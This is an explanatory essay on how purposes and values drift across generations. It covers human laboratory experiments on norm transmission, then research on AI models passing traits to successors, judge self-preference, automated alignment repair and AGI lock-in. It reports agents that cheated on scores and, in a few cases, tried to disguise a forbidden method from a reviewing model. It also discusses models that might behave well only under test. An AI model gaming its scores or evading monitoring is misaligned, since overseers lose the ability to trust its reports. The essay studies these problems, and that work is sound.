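Organizations can also change purpose at the same time. The 424 foundations in Irvin's study reduced their religious giving while Americans were becoming less religious. If one national trend caused most of that change, the foundations are closer to a single observation than to 424 for estimating a rate. Foundations created just before a religious revival might have kept supporting churches for decades, even with the same kinds of founders, boards and heirs.

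## Laboratory groups whose members are replaced

Irvin could not separate the effect of new trustees from the effect of changes in the country. Social psychologists can better isolate the effect of new members by replacing everyone in a small group while keeping the task, room and instructions the same.

The usual design starts with plants, people who work for the experimenter but pose as ordinary participants. The plants agree in advance to behave in some peculiar way, and newcomers tend to copy them. The experimenter replaces the plants one at a time with new participants, then keeps replacing the longest-serving member. Each replacement begins a new "generation". Eventually nobody in the group has met a plant, so any trace of the peculiar behavior must have come through other participants.

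### The moving light

Several of these experiments use an illusion in which a small stationary light in a dark room seems to move. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Muzafer Sherif explained that the illusion suited his research because viewers have no objective basis of comparison. They therefore rely heavily on what other people report.

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the illusion to start a false tradition, with confederates posing as participants. People in groups without confederates saw the light move about 4 inches on average, but the confederates claimed to see 15 or 16. The experiment had six conditions, as MacNeil and Sherif recount in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976). Two were controls without confederates, in which people judged the light alone or in groups of three. The other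 four used groups of two to four people, including one to three confederates. The largest groups began with three confederates and one genuine participant. One confederate left after each generation, so the fourth generation was the first with only genuine participants.

Estimates fell sharply towards the normal figure in all four conditions, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought the strongest conditions might produce a tradition that lasted without visibly weakening. The number of plants made little clear difference. Some exaggeration did outlast the plants by several generations, so participants had passed part of it on to people who never heard it from a plant.

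They explained the decline by suggesting that each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people he learned from. Small reductions of this kind add up. If a group's average moves a fraction *p* of the way back to the natural estimate at each replacement, the gap after *n* replacements is

gapₙ = gap₀ (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a planted estimate of 16 inches, a natural one of 4 and *p* = 10%, the average falls to about 11 inches after five replacements and to 5.5 after twenty. Unlike the earlier 5% risk of losing a purpose at each handoff, this loss is gradual, because every newcomer shifts the norm slightly towards the estimate he would have given alone.

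### Moderate and extreme norms

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that Jacobs and Campbell's norm had collapsed quickly because it was so implausible. Groups judging the light normally give answers spread over about 7 inches, while Jacobs and Campbell's plants had all said 15 or 16. So MacNeil and Sherif gave their own plants a 7-inch range and compared two norms, one centered on 12 inches and the other on 18. A third set of groups had no plants.

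The participants were boys of 16 to 19 who did not know one another. They believed they were helping to find out how accurately people judge distances in the dark. In each generation, all four members called out 30 estimates.

| Generation | Membership | 12-inch norm: average estimate | Within the planted range | 18-inch norm: average estimate | Within the planted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
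| 1 | Three plants, one participant | 11.8 in. | 98% | 17.4 in. | 95% |
| 4 | First group without plants | 11.2 in. | 91% | 15.9 in. | 63% |
| 7 | Nobody who had heard a plant | 9.9 in. | 72% | 8.2 in. | 5% |
| 11 | Last group | 7.3 in. | 27% | 6.5 in. | 2% |

The description of the seventh generation assumes that the longest-serving member left each time. If so, the moderate norm had largely survived after everyone who learned it first-hand had left, and the extreme norm had almost disappeared.

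Newcomers apparently discounted the extreme norm by a larger proportion than the moderate one. Between the fourth generation and the eleventh, the gap from the natural estimate shrank by about 23% per generation for the extreme norm and 12% for the moderate one. The extreme norm would have dropped by more inches even at an equal rate, because it started further from the natural estimate. But by the seventh generation, the groups that had started at 18 inches were giving lower estimates than those that had started at 12. Newcomers seem to have partly disbelieved the extreme norm as well as drifted away from it. However, MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, so the exact rates are unreliable.

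The experiment also doesn't test their explanation of the earlier result. Both planted ranges were equally wide, so it shows the effect of a norm's distance from normal judgment, not its narrowness. Jacobs and Campbell had also seated people 8 feet from the light instead of 16, which may have made large movements harder to believe.

In the groups without planted members, average estimates stayed between about 4 and 6 inches for eight generations. This could be because members taught newcomers well, or because newcomers would have given similar estimates anyway. Similarly, an organization may appear faithful to its purpose because that purpose appeals to most people who join, even if older members have taught newer ones very little.

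### Procedures that were no harder than the alternatives

In 1971, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan used a number game instead of the light. Three players each chose a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, and tried to make the three numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. For a target of 17, for example, two players might always choose 5 while the third made up the difference. Weick and Gilfillan taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced the players over 11 generations.

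Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. MacNeil and Sherif report that the experimenters told each new player the group's procedure, so the groups switched even though every newcomer had heard the official version. The easy procedures lasted throughout the experiment, although others would have worked equally well.

An arbitrary practice can therefore last if newcomers have no reason to prefer another. The game also gave newcomers a reason to conform, because one player using a different procedure would make the group miss its target. In the light experiment, by contrast, someone who saw the light move 4 inches could say so without spoiling anyone else's answer.

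MacNeil and Sherif's examples from outside the laboratory fit this distinction. English spelling is awkward, but a writer who spells by ear is harder to read, so nearly everyone keeps the old rules. Before the Second World War, American enlisted men addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught this to the first conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still did it. Civilians had no similar custom, and too many of them were arriving for the old soldiers to influence.

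### A person, an organization or an office

Participants in the light experiments heard the planted norm as other people's opinions. Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, asked whether the same estimate would last longer if it seemed to come from an institution. Some participants heard it as one person's view, some as an organization's practice, and others as the judgment of someone who held office in that organization.

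Zucker measured how uniform the estimate stayed from one generation to the next, how well people maintained it, and how strongly they resisted changing it. On all three measures, the estimate was more durable when its presentation was more institutional. It was least durable when presented as a stranger's opinion and most durable when presented as the office-holder's judgment. In a later review, Zucker (1987) described an institutional practice as one that people treat as a rule or external fact and that does not depend on particular individuals. A newcomer who takes an estimate as the way things are done has less reason to compare it with what he sees, and Weber's authority of office works in a similar way.

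Participants may also have conformed because talk of offices led them to guess that the experimenter wanted them to follow the office-holder. Even if the effect is real, it is unlikely to favor the founder's version. If an estimate has already fallen from 12 inches to 9 before someone attaches an office to it, the office will presumably help preserve the 9-inch estimate. The Franciscan chapter at Metz likewise protected Gregory's reading of the Rule rather than Francis's.

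### When newcomers cannot predict the result

Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary belief, so any belief that lasted, even a superstition, must have some value to the people who held it. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) gives a reason to doubt this. It describes an experiment in which people built towers of dry spaghetti in a transmission chain, taking part one after another and learning from those before them. Researchers have since made similar chains with language models.

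Each of the 20 chains had five people, who never met. Each person studied photographs of the two previous towers, then spent seven minutes building one from spaghetti and modeling clay. Taller towers earned more money. The experimenters had built the first two towers in each chain, using either a square-based "cubic" design or a three-legged "tripod". Only the first two participants in each chain saw any of these originals.

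In half the chains, participants knew that only height determined their pay. Participants in the other chains heard that their towers would first undergo five minutes of structural tests, and that they would lose money if their tower collapsed. The experimenter actually ran no tests and just sat beside the finished tower for five minutes.

Caldwell and Eve found that the third, fourth and fifth towers still resembled the original design more than chance would predict when builders expected tests, but not when builders expected none. They left out two chains run at a science center, where people were less likely to believe the tests would happen, but including those chains did not change which results were significant.

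The uncertainty preserved the worse design, the cubic one, as well as the better one, the tripod. Chains that started with the tripod built taller towers overall. In the cubic chains that expected tests, the last three builders kept an average of 2.5 of the design's four distinguishing features, compared with 1.1 in those that did not expect tests. Caldwell and Eve had predicted that uncertainty would matter more for the worse design, but the difference between designs was not clear enough to confirm this.

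Copying was sensible for the builders, because they believed that the towers in the photographs had already survived the tests and were safer than something new. Trustees of an old foundation may reason the same way, since they can see that its methods have not ruined it but cannot easily tell whether different ones would have done more good. Newcomers have less need to copy when anyone can check the results. Whether that helps the founder depends on which results are checked, since a builder paid by height will give up a short tower even if the founder liked it.

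Newcomers can also make improvements. Caldwell and Eve describe earlier experiments in which participants built paper planes or spaghetti towers without starting from a planted design. The planes and towers improved over the generations because people kept what worked and changed the rest.

### How much the groups have in common

These experiments suggest that whether a norm lasts depends heavily on what newcomers would do unprompted. A norm can last with little help if it is close to their own judgment or no harder to follow than the alternatives, but one they find implausible or laborious will probably weaken unless something else supports it. An office or uncertainty about the alternatives can provide some of that support. However, the experimenters tested these influences separately, so their results don't show whether an office would have preserved the 18-inch norm.

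The light experiments also isolate the effect of replacing people less well than they seem to. Neither Jacobs and Campbell nor MacNeil and Sherif included a group that heard the plants and then kept the same members for the remaining rounds. If such a group's estimates also fell, some of the decline would come from people trusting their own eyes again once the plants had gone.

### A light and a purpose

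Judging how far a light moves is also very different from holding a purpose. The boys in MacNeil and Sherif's experiment had not chosen to join a cause, did not expect to see one another again, and lost nothing by changing their answers. MacNeil and Sherif accept much of this criticism, writing that their task does not even approximate the personal involvement of politics or religion, where attitudes may persist for generations after they stop serving the people who hold them.

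On that view, real missions should last longer than a norm for estimates of a light. But the participants also had little to gain by abandoning the norm, since they had no salaries to protect, donors to please or careers that depended on a change of direction. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how long real missions last, because low stakes removed both the devotion that preserves a purpose and some of the interests that corrupt it.

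The best reply to the objection is *Personality and Attitude Change Through Normative Pressure* (Colman, 1968), which used the same design on a question people cared about. Colman chose attitudes towards Africans at the University of Cape Town because he thought hardly any issue mattered more to students there. Plants responded aloud to a series of statements, and their responses were either all strongly favorable to Africans or all strongly hostile. Newcomers then replaced the plants one by one. A comparison group answered the same statements alone and in writing. In total, 226 people took part.

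Colman expected the planted participants' influence to decline over the generations. He found extreme changes in the attitudes people expressed, and concluded that he had reproduced in the laboratory the way groups perpetuate such attitudes. So the process also occurs on questions where people have opinions of their own.

Colman did not show that people's convictions had changed, because the students in the experimental groups answered in front of one another, and his theory was that people adjust the attitudes they express in order to be judged favorably. A student who gave hostile answers in a hostile group may have kept his old opinions. This made no difference to the next newcomer, who could hear only what the others said. Similarly, a board of trustees could keep up a founder's purpose for years, with each member supporting it because the others seem to, until one of them admits that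 he never believed in it.

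## Experiments on values passed between AI models

Colman could record only what his students said in front of one another. Researchers who experiment on AI models can also examine a model's internal state and repeat a handoff many times with one detail changed. Since 2025 they have learned a lot about what happens when one model trains, judges or repairs another, though mostly by studying small models and simple traits.

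### Preferences hidden in numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a preference through apparently unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, researchers take two copies of a model and tell one, the "teacher", that it loves owls. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains words. Then they fine-tune the other copy, the "student", by training it a little further on the remaining lists until it produces similar ones. When asked for its favorite animal, the student tends to name owls more often than a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

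Cloud's main experiments used an OpenAI fine-tuning service that no longer exists. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) therefore repeated the work on smaller models that anyone can download. In the largest reported effect, student models based on Alibaba's Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after learning from a Trump-loving teacher, compared with 0.06% after learning from an ordinary one. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal.

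Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer by the models' shared starting point. A model's behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Suppose fine-tuning has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. This changes its output on a given input by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. If a student with the same starting weights takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights shift by

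Δ = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two shifts is *d*·Δ = η|*Jd*|², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student in the teacher's general direction or not at all. This doesn't guarantee that it will acquire the love of owls in particular. If the student starts from different weights, the same shift would have different effects and the argument no longer applies.

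In Cloud's experiments, transfer mostly failed between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that some transfer still occurs, but it is usually much weaker. They used versions of Pythia, a very small model, that differed in starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They counted how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the control group.

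| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The numbers were also more closely related to the preference than they looked. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students from another model family, OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%.

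Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, students named wolves in 50% of answers under the same system prompt as in training but only 13% with no system prompt, not far above the original 9%. Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not necessary. But Nief's results are good evidence that the transfer is fragile.

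### Ten generations of owls

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen that learned only from its predecessor's numbers, then produced numbers for the next student. The original teachers named owls in every answer, the first students in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%. The unmodified model never named owls in 300 attempts.

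After the first handoff, the rate fell by an average of about 10% per generation, similar to how quickly MacNeil and Sherif's moderate norm for the moving light faded. The loss slowed as the chain went on, so assuming a constant loss would underestimate how much of the preference survives in later generations.

When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never named an owl. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. When the researchers added this difference to the original model's activity, it began naming owls in about 19% of answers, again without the system prompt. A tester who looked only at the students' answers could have concluded that the preference had disappeared.

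These chains were not typical, because the researchers chose two of the three for teachers that produced many usable lists. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random starting settings, the share of answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote so many words that few lists remained to train a student. Testing only for owls might also miss some inherited traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up traits related to the teacher's.

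In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits that were visible in the training text, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a tendency to give harmful advice. When each generation was a fresh copy trained on its predecessor's output, traits mostly persisted or faded. In 270 trials that used documents as training data, a trait grew substantially stronger only 12 times. When traits did grow, the models usually became less coherent. In an experiment with chat answers, a model meant to be superstitiously optimistic ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

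Roe and colleagues got a different result when they kept training the same model instead of starting each generation afresh. They gave it pairs of answers, one from its latest version and one from the original model, and trained it to favor the newer answer. Optimism and mystical bliss then grew with each cycle, in some runs to an extreme. The growth mostly vanished when they went back to the original model each time. So whether small changes accumulate seems to depend heavily on how much of the previous generation developers carry forward.

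Models can also lose things by chance. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained twelve generations of a simple word-prediction model, starting from *Moby-Dick* or *On the Origin of Species*. Rare words disappeared at almost exactly the rate expected from random sampling. A value that a model rarely has reason to express might be lost the same way, but the study counted only words.

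Vo and colleagues acknowledge that ten generations are too few to show whether a slowly fading trait will vanish or level off. A fondness for owls is also a poor stand-in for a purpose, because it rarely conflicts with anything else a model has learned. Honesty has to hold in thousands of situations, some of which reward lying. Experiments on favorite animals cannot show whether honesty is more likely to last longer than the fondness for owls, because developers reinforce it in every generation, or to survive in ordinary conversation but fail where it matters most.

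### Text passed along a chain

A model can also influence a later one by writing to it, with no training involved. Its weights stay the same, so any drift is in the text. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models. At each step the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then related each text's final score on some property, such as length, to its initial score:

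final = *a* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings every text towards the same value, *a*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. If *a* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.5, the attractor is 600 characters. One chain would lengthen a text of 200 characters to 400 and shorten one of 1,000 to 800.

Rude or abusive language quickly fell to almost nothing. Some models made the texts longer, while others made them shorter. Texts drifted most when models continued them and least when models rephrased them, so tighter instructions preserved more of the original.

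Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 steps with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They started one set of chains with a short news story about library repairs and tracked 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, while quotations and words that expressed doubt usually disappeared within a few steps.

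In another experiment, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. All of them moved towards moderate confidence, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. Copies of a text that set out three views on data privacy kept fewer than one view on average, though the researchers detected views by keywords and may have missed some paraphrases. At the start, every copy included the point that each view involved trade-offs, but only 59% still did at the end.

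A founding text passed along such a chain would probably lose its qualifications before its main subject. But Ghafouri and Ferrara told each model to share the "important parts", which encouraged it to leave things out. AI developers can also give each generation the original document instead of its predecessor's summary.

Stating the goal correctly may not be enough to prevent drift, however. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models that had to pursue a set goal in simulated stock trading. Most of the recent models kept to the goal even under deliberate pressure, but many of them drifted when they took over from a weaker agent and could see a record of its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting.

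How much drift researchers find also depends on where they start measuring. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play people with assigned values and talk to one another. By a strict measure, only 1.9% of the characters that GPT-4o played drifted, but the group as a whole moved away from its assigned values and towards emphasizing physical and economic security. The strict measure compared each character with its own first two conversations, so it missed any departure from the assigned values that had already happened by then.

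### Models as judges

Developers often use models to grade other models' answers and then train on the grades, so the grader's biases can affect the next generation of models. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported signs that models favor their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) says that later work, including a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, calls this self-preference. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a good model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best.

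*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured models' bias toward their own answers by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer to a medical question. If a model ranks its own answer second and outside judges rank it fourth on average, the gap is two places, regardless of the answer's quality. Every model in the study ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. The gap may exaggerate each model's bias, because if the outside judges also ranked their own answers too high, they would have pushed the others down.

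Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias; the judges were slightly less biased when they could see which model had written each answer. Removing the scoring guide did not reduce it either, and earlier research had found self-preference even under fully objective criteria. Kanter thought managers favored people like themselves because performance was hard to measure. These results suggest that clearer criteria alone would not stop models from favoring their own work.

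Self-preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models from their own family and others that behave similarly. It also cites work linking self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. A judge may therefore be choosing familiar wording, and models that share wording don't necessarily share values.

Self-preference could still contribute to drift. In Roe's experiments, traits grew when training consistently favored the latest model's answers, and a judge biased towards its own answers might have the same effect. The experiments did not test this, because the researchers fixed the preference in advance instead of having a judge choose the answers. The bias also matters for measurements of AI progress. Anthropic, for example, used another Claude as the judge when it compared Claude's suggestions with its researchers' decisions.

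### Repairing alignment failures

No one tried to correct the drift in any of the chain experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do so. They gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to fix one fault in a small model. The ten faults were sycophancy, compliance with disguised harmful requests, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and concealing uncertainty.

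The agents read earlier research, devised training methods and tried them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. On each test, their score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to maximize the geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models.

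Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, though one might have after a second try.

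The most relevant experiment for AI succession used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. An older model may therefore be able to correct a newer one, at least for faults that people have already identified and can measure. The scores don't show how the two versions compared on anything else, and the researchers did not test whether the repairs would survive further training.

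The agents doing the repairs also needed monitoring, because they cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden method from the model that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

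### Constitutions and specifications

An AI model's founding text can directly shape its training. Under a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the rewrites. A model also uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and developers train on those choices. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a much longer document that explains its reasons, as James Duke did for his trustees. Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to write and rank training examples, so current models help interpret the text for their successors.

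OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. It sets out, among other things, which instructions a model should follow when instructions from different sources conflict. In a related method, deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains models to recall the text of its safety rules and reason about them before answering.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested whether models follow such documents in situations the documents do not describe. It used new prompts based on more than 100 statements in developers' guidelines to test 16 models from six companies. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%, even though each company's own models did the judging. Later studies of self-preference suggest the true gaps could be larger.

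*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) gave twelve models problems in which two legitimate principles conflicted. The models' answers diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases, partly because the model specifications contained contradictions and ambiguities. Some apparent disobedience may therefore occur where the specification gives no clear answer.

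### Successive released models

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a developer's intended values through several released models, each of which helped to train the next. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of successive models, which don't establish how much the older models influenced the newer ones. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how a model's stance on topics such as immigration changes, but only during that model's own training.

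*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive GPT (GPT-2 to GPT-5), Qwen and Llama models. In all three families, the values that models expressed became more concentrated over time. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant also shifted these values, in directions that differed between models. Greater concentration shows that a model's answers have become more consistent with each other, but they may still differ from its predecessor's.

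*The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 changes in trust-related test scores from one generation of an open chat model to the next. The average change was 8 points, up or down, while a simple statistical model predicted about 2 points from chance. Nearly half the changes were for the worse. Developers may have accepted some of these declines in exchange for improvements elsewhere, in which case those declines were not drift.

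## Where the comparison with AI succession fails

The experiments on AI models cover only short chains and simple traits, so predictions about a long series of real successors have to rest on how AI systems differ from friars, trustees and heirs. Some of these differences should make drift less likely than it is among people, and others more likely. The most basic difference is where a successor's values come from.

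### Values from outside and values from training

A human successor arrives with values formed elsewhere. Osamu Matsuda, for example, had already worked in a bank when the Suzuki family adopted him. An organization can select such people and train them further, as the Forest Service did with its rangers, but it cannot control their first twenty or thirty years. An AI model has no earlier life, and its values come largely from training that its makers chose. If they dislike the result, they can change the training and make another model.

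Drift should be less likely between generations of AI systems than between generations of human leaders. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that societies have changed partly because each generation fails to inherit its parents' values. That could end once most new minds are AI systems whose preferences people design.

However, choosing a model's training does not guarantee that its makers get the values they intended. The training starts with more human writing than anyone could read, and in subliminal learning, a model can pick up another model's preference by training on lists of numbers the other model generated. The makers can also drift. If a company's leaders gradually come to care more about revenue than their founding text suggests, they will choose training to match, and an obedient model will carry the new priorities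 forward. The history of human organizations applies directly to those leaders, even if the comparison with AI fails.

### Copies and stored originals

When Gregory IX claimed in *Quo elongati* to know what Francis had intended, Francis was dead and could not contradict him. A developer can keep an old model's weights, start it up years later and ask what it intended. Forethought compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

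Stored minds are central to the argument of *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that people have built AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that an institution staffed by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, but take no position on whether this is likely or desirable.

Their case begins with error correction, which in its simplest form means storing several copies of each piece of data and regularly resetting them all to the majority's value. In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Trammell, who also wrote about the waqfs, asked what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden assumed that a bit in ordinary computer memory has a chance *p* of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any day. If the computer keeps five copies of each bit and resets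 them daily, the majority goes wrong only when three copies flip on the same day. The chance of that is about

10*p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

With a single copy, any bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. Three copies would still leave a million or more errors in the petabyte, but five would give it a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Guarding against earthquakes and careless operators takes five such sets in different places, or 25 petabytes in all. Trammell wondered whether a civilization that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to rivals. Finnveden replied that it would need to protect only a few crucial files this way, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

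A company that replaces its models every few months can easily keep exact copies of the old ones. But a more capable successor has different weights, so its developers still have to train the old values into it. AI developers can therefore preserve a predecessor more completely than any religious order could, but they won't necessarily be better at passing on its values.

How much a stored founder would help depends on how much mission drift is caused by leaders dying, and *AGI and Lock-in* cites mixed evidence on this. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A stored founder could also make founder-fixation worse. Disney's executives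 had to guess what Walt would do. If they could have asked the Walt of 1966, they might have deferred to him for even longer.

### Learning that shifts values

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, it does not prevent a mind from changing because it has correctly processed new information. An AI system in charge of anything has to learn facts and adjust its habits. If its goals were stored separately, learning would not change them. But people's values seem to be spread across many intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI systems are similar, experience might occasionally change their goals.

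Goals also rely on concepts whose meaning can change. Ada Marsh wanted dockers to read their contracts. Once every phone can read a contract aloud, an AI trustee has to decide whether a docker who listens to his contract counts as having learned to read.

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly proposes giving less power to systems that have been learning for a long time and more to ones fresh from storage. For routine work, the institution would often reset systems to a well-tested state. Where the work requires long experience, less experienced systems would supervise the ones doing it. The supervisors might misjudge individual actions but could still stop a catastrophic one. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution would start up an original copy, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for a ruling.

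Suppose Marsh had spent her last winter explaining her fund to an AI model, which the trustees then stored. In 2020 they restart it and ask whether to take the council's money for lessons in online forms. Its knowledge predates websites, so somebody has to brief it, and a trustee who wants the grant could easily slant the briefing towards accepting it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would start several copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the case. If the rulings depend on the order, something other than Marsh's purpose is affecting them. They would also suspect drift if an experienced system contradicted a clear statement of the original values, or if a less informed copy rejected the experienced system's conclusion after hearing a fair summary. They concede in a footnote that it is easy to summarize a good decision so that it sounds terrible.

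One proposal is to use majority votes to counter drift that is effectively random. If learning has an independent 10% chance of leading each of five AI trustees astray, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source. If some line of thought kept leading AI systems away from the original values, a very cautious institution could forbid it, or in the extreme case stop doing philosophy altogether. They also warn that AI systems may be capable of suffering harm, so constantly resetting and testing them could be a moral catastrophe.

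Their institution has advantages that no AI company has. It dominates the world, so it can work slowly, use inefficient methods and ban rival systems, and it needs AI only about as capable as people. A company trying to release a better model before its competitors do can't take its time. The argument therefore gives good reason to think AI succession could be far steadier than human succession, but much less reason to expect that it will be.

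### Tests and rival desires

A board may know how a candidate handled one or two crises, but a developer can test a model in thousands of simulated ones, including high-stakes situations designed to bring out bad behavior, and rerun any of them with one detail changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also hope that developers will learn to read a system's thoughts directly. Such evidence would be much better than newspaper editorials about a judge.

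On the other hand, testers mostly find what they look for. Vo's experiment showed that a preference can survive inside a model without appearing in its answers. A model that can tell a test from ordinary work might also behave well only during tests. On balance, testing probably makes AI drift less likely, and it helps more the more closely the tests resemble later use.

AI staff may also lack the private interests that Weber and Michels blamed for mission drift, since an AI system has no pension or children. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, designers who understood how to instill goals could build systems that pursue a task more single-mindedly than people do.

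But developers do not yet have that understanding, and training can give models aims that compete with the intended ones. The agents that repaired small models for Chen and colleagues sometimes cheated to get a better score. The company developing the models also still depends on investors and customers, so the kind of drift Selznick described could continue even if no model sought personal gain.

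### One flaw in every copy

Majority votes work only if the voters make different mistakes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for large ones, since a meteor that hits a computer damages all its data at once. Copies of one model resemble the waqfs that a single conquest could destroy. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the five AI trustees share a flaw that leads them all to the same wrong answer. The majority would then be wrong nearly 3% of the time, and adding a thousand copies could not bring that below 2%. Human trustees share blind spots too, especially if they choose people like themselves, but no two are identical.

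Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, made a related objection when a summary of *AGI and Lock-in* appeared online in October 2022. He imagined a civilization committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that would produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but a flaw in reasoning that is widespread among the civilization's AI systems makes it convincing, so they adopt a design that serves some other end. If the stored founder has the same flaw, it will be convinced too, so consulting it will not help. Dai also doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably caught such reasoning.

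Finnveden broadly agreed. He said a civilization could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. He thought it would be hard to stay wrong forever with unlimited time and open-minded people, but he was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views. This exception is a problem because an institution built to prevent drift is designed to preserve its current views. As a filter, he suggested barring AI systems from anything that looked like ethics or philosophy, but added that this seemed a bad idea.

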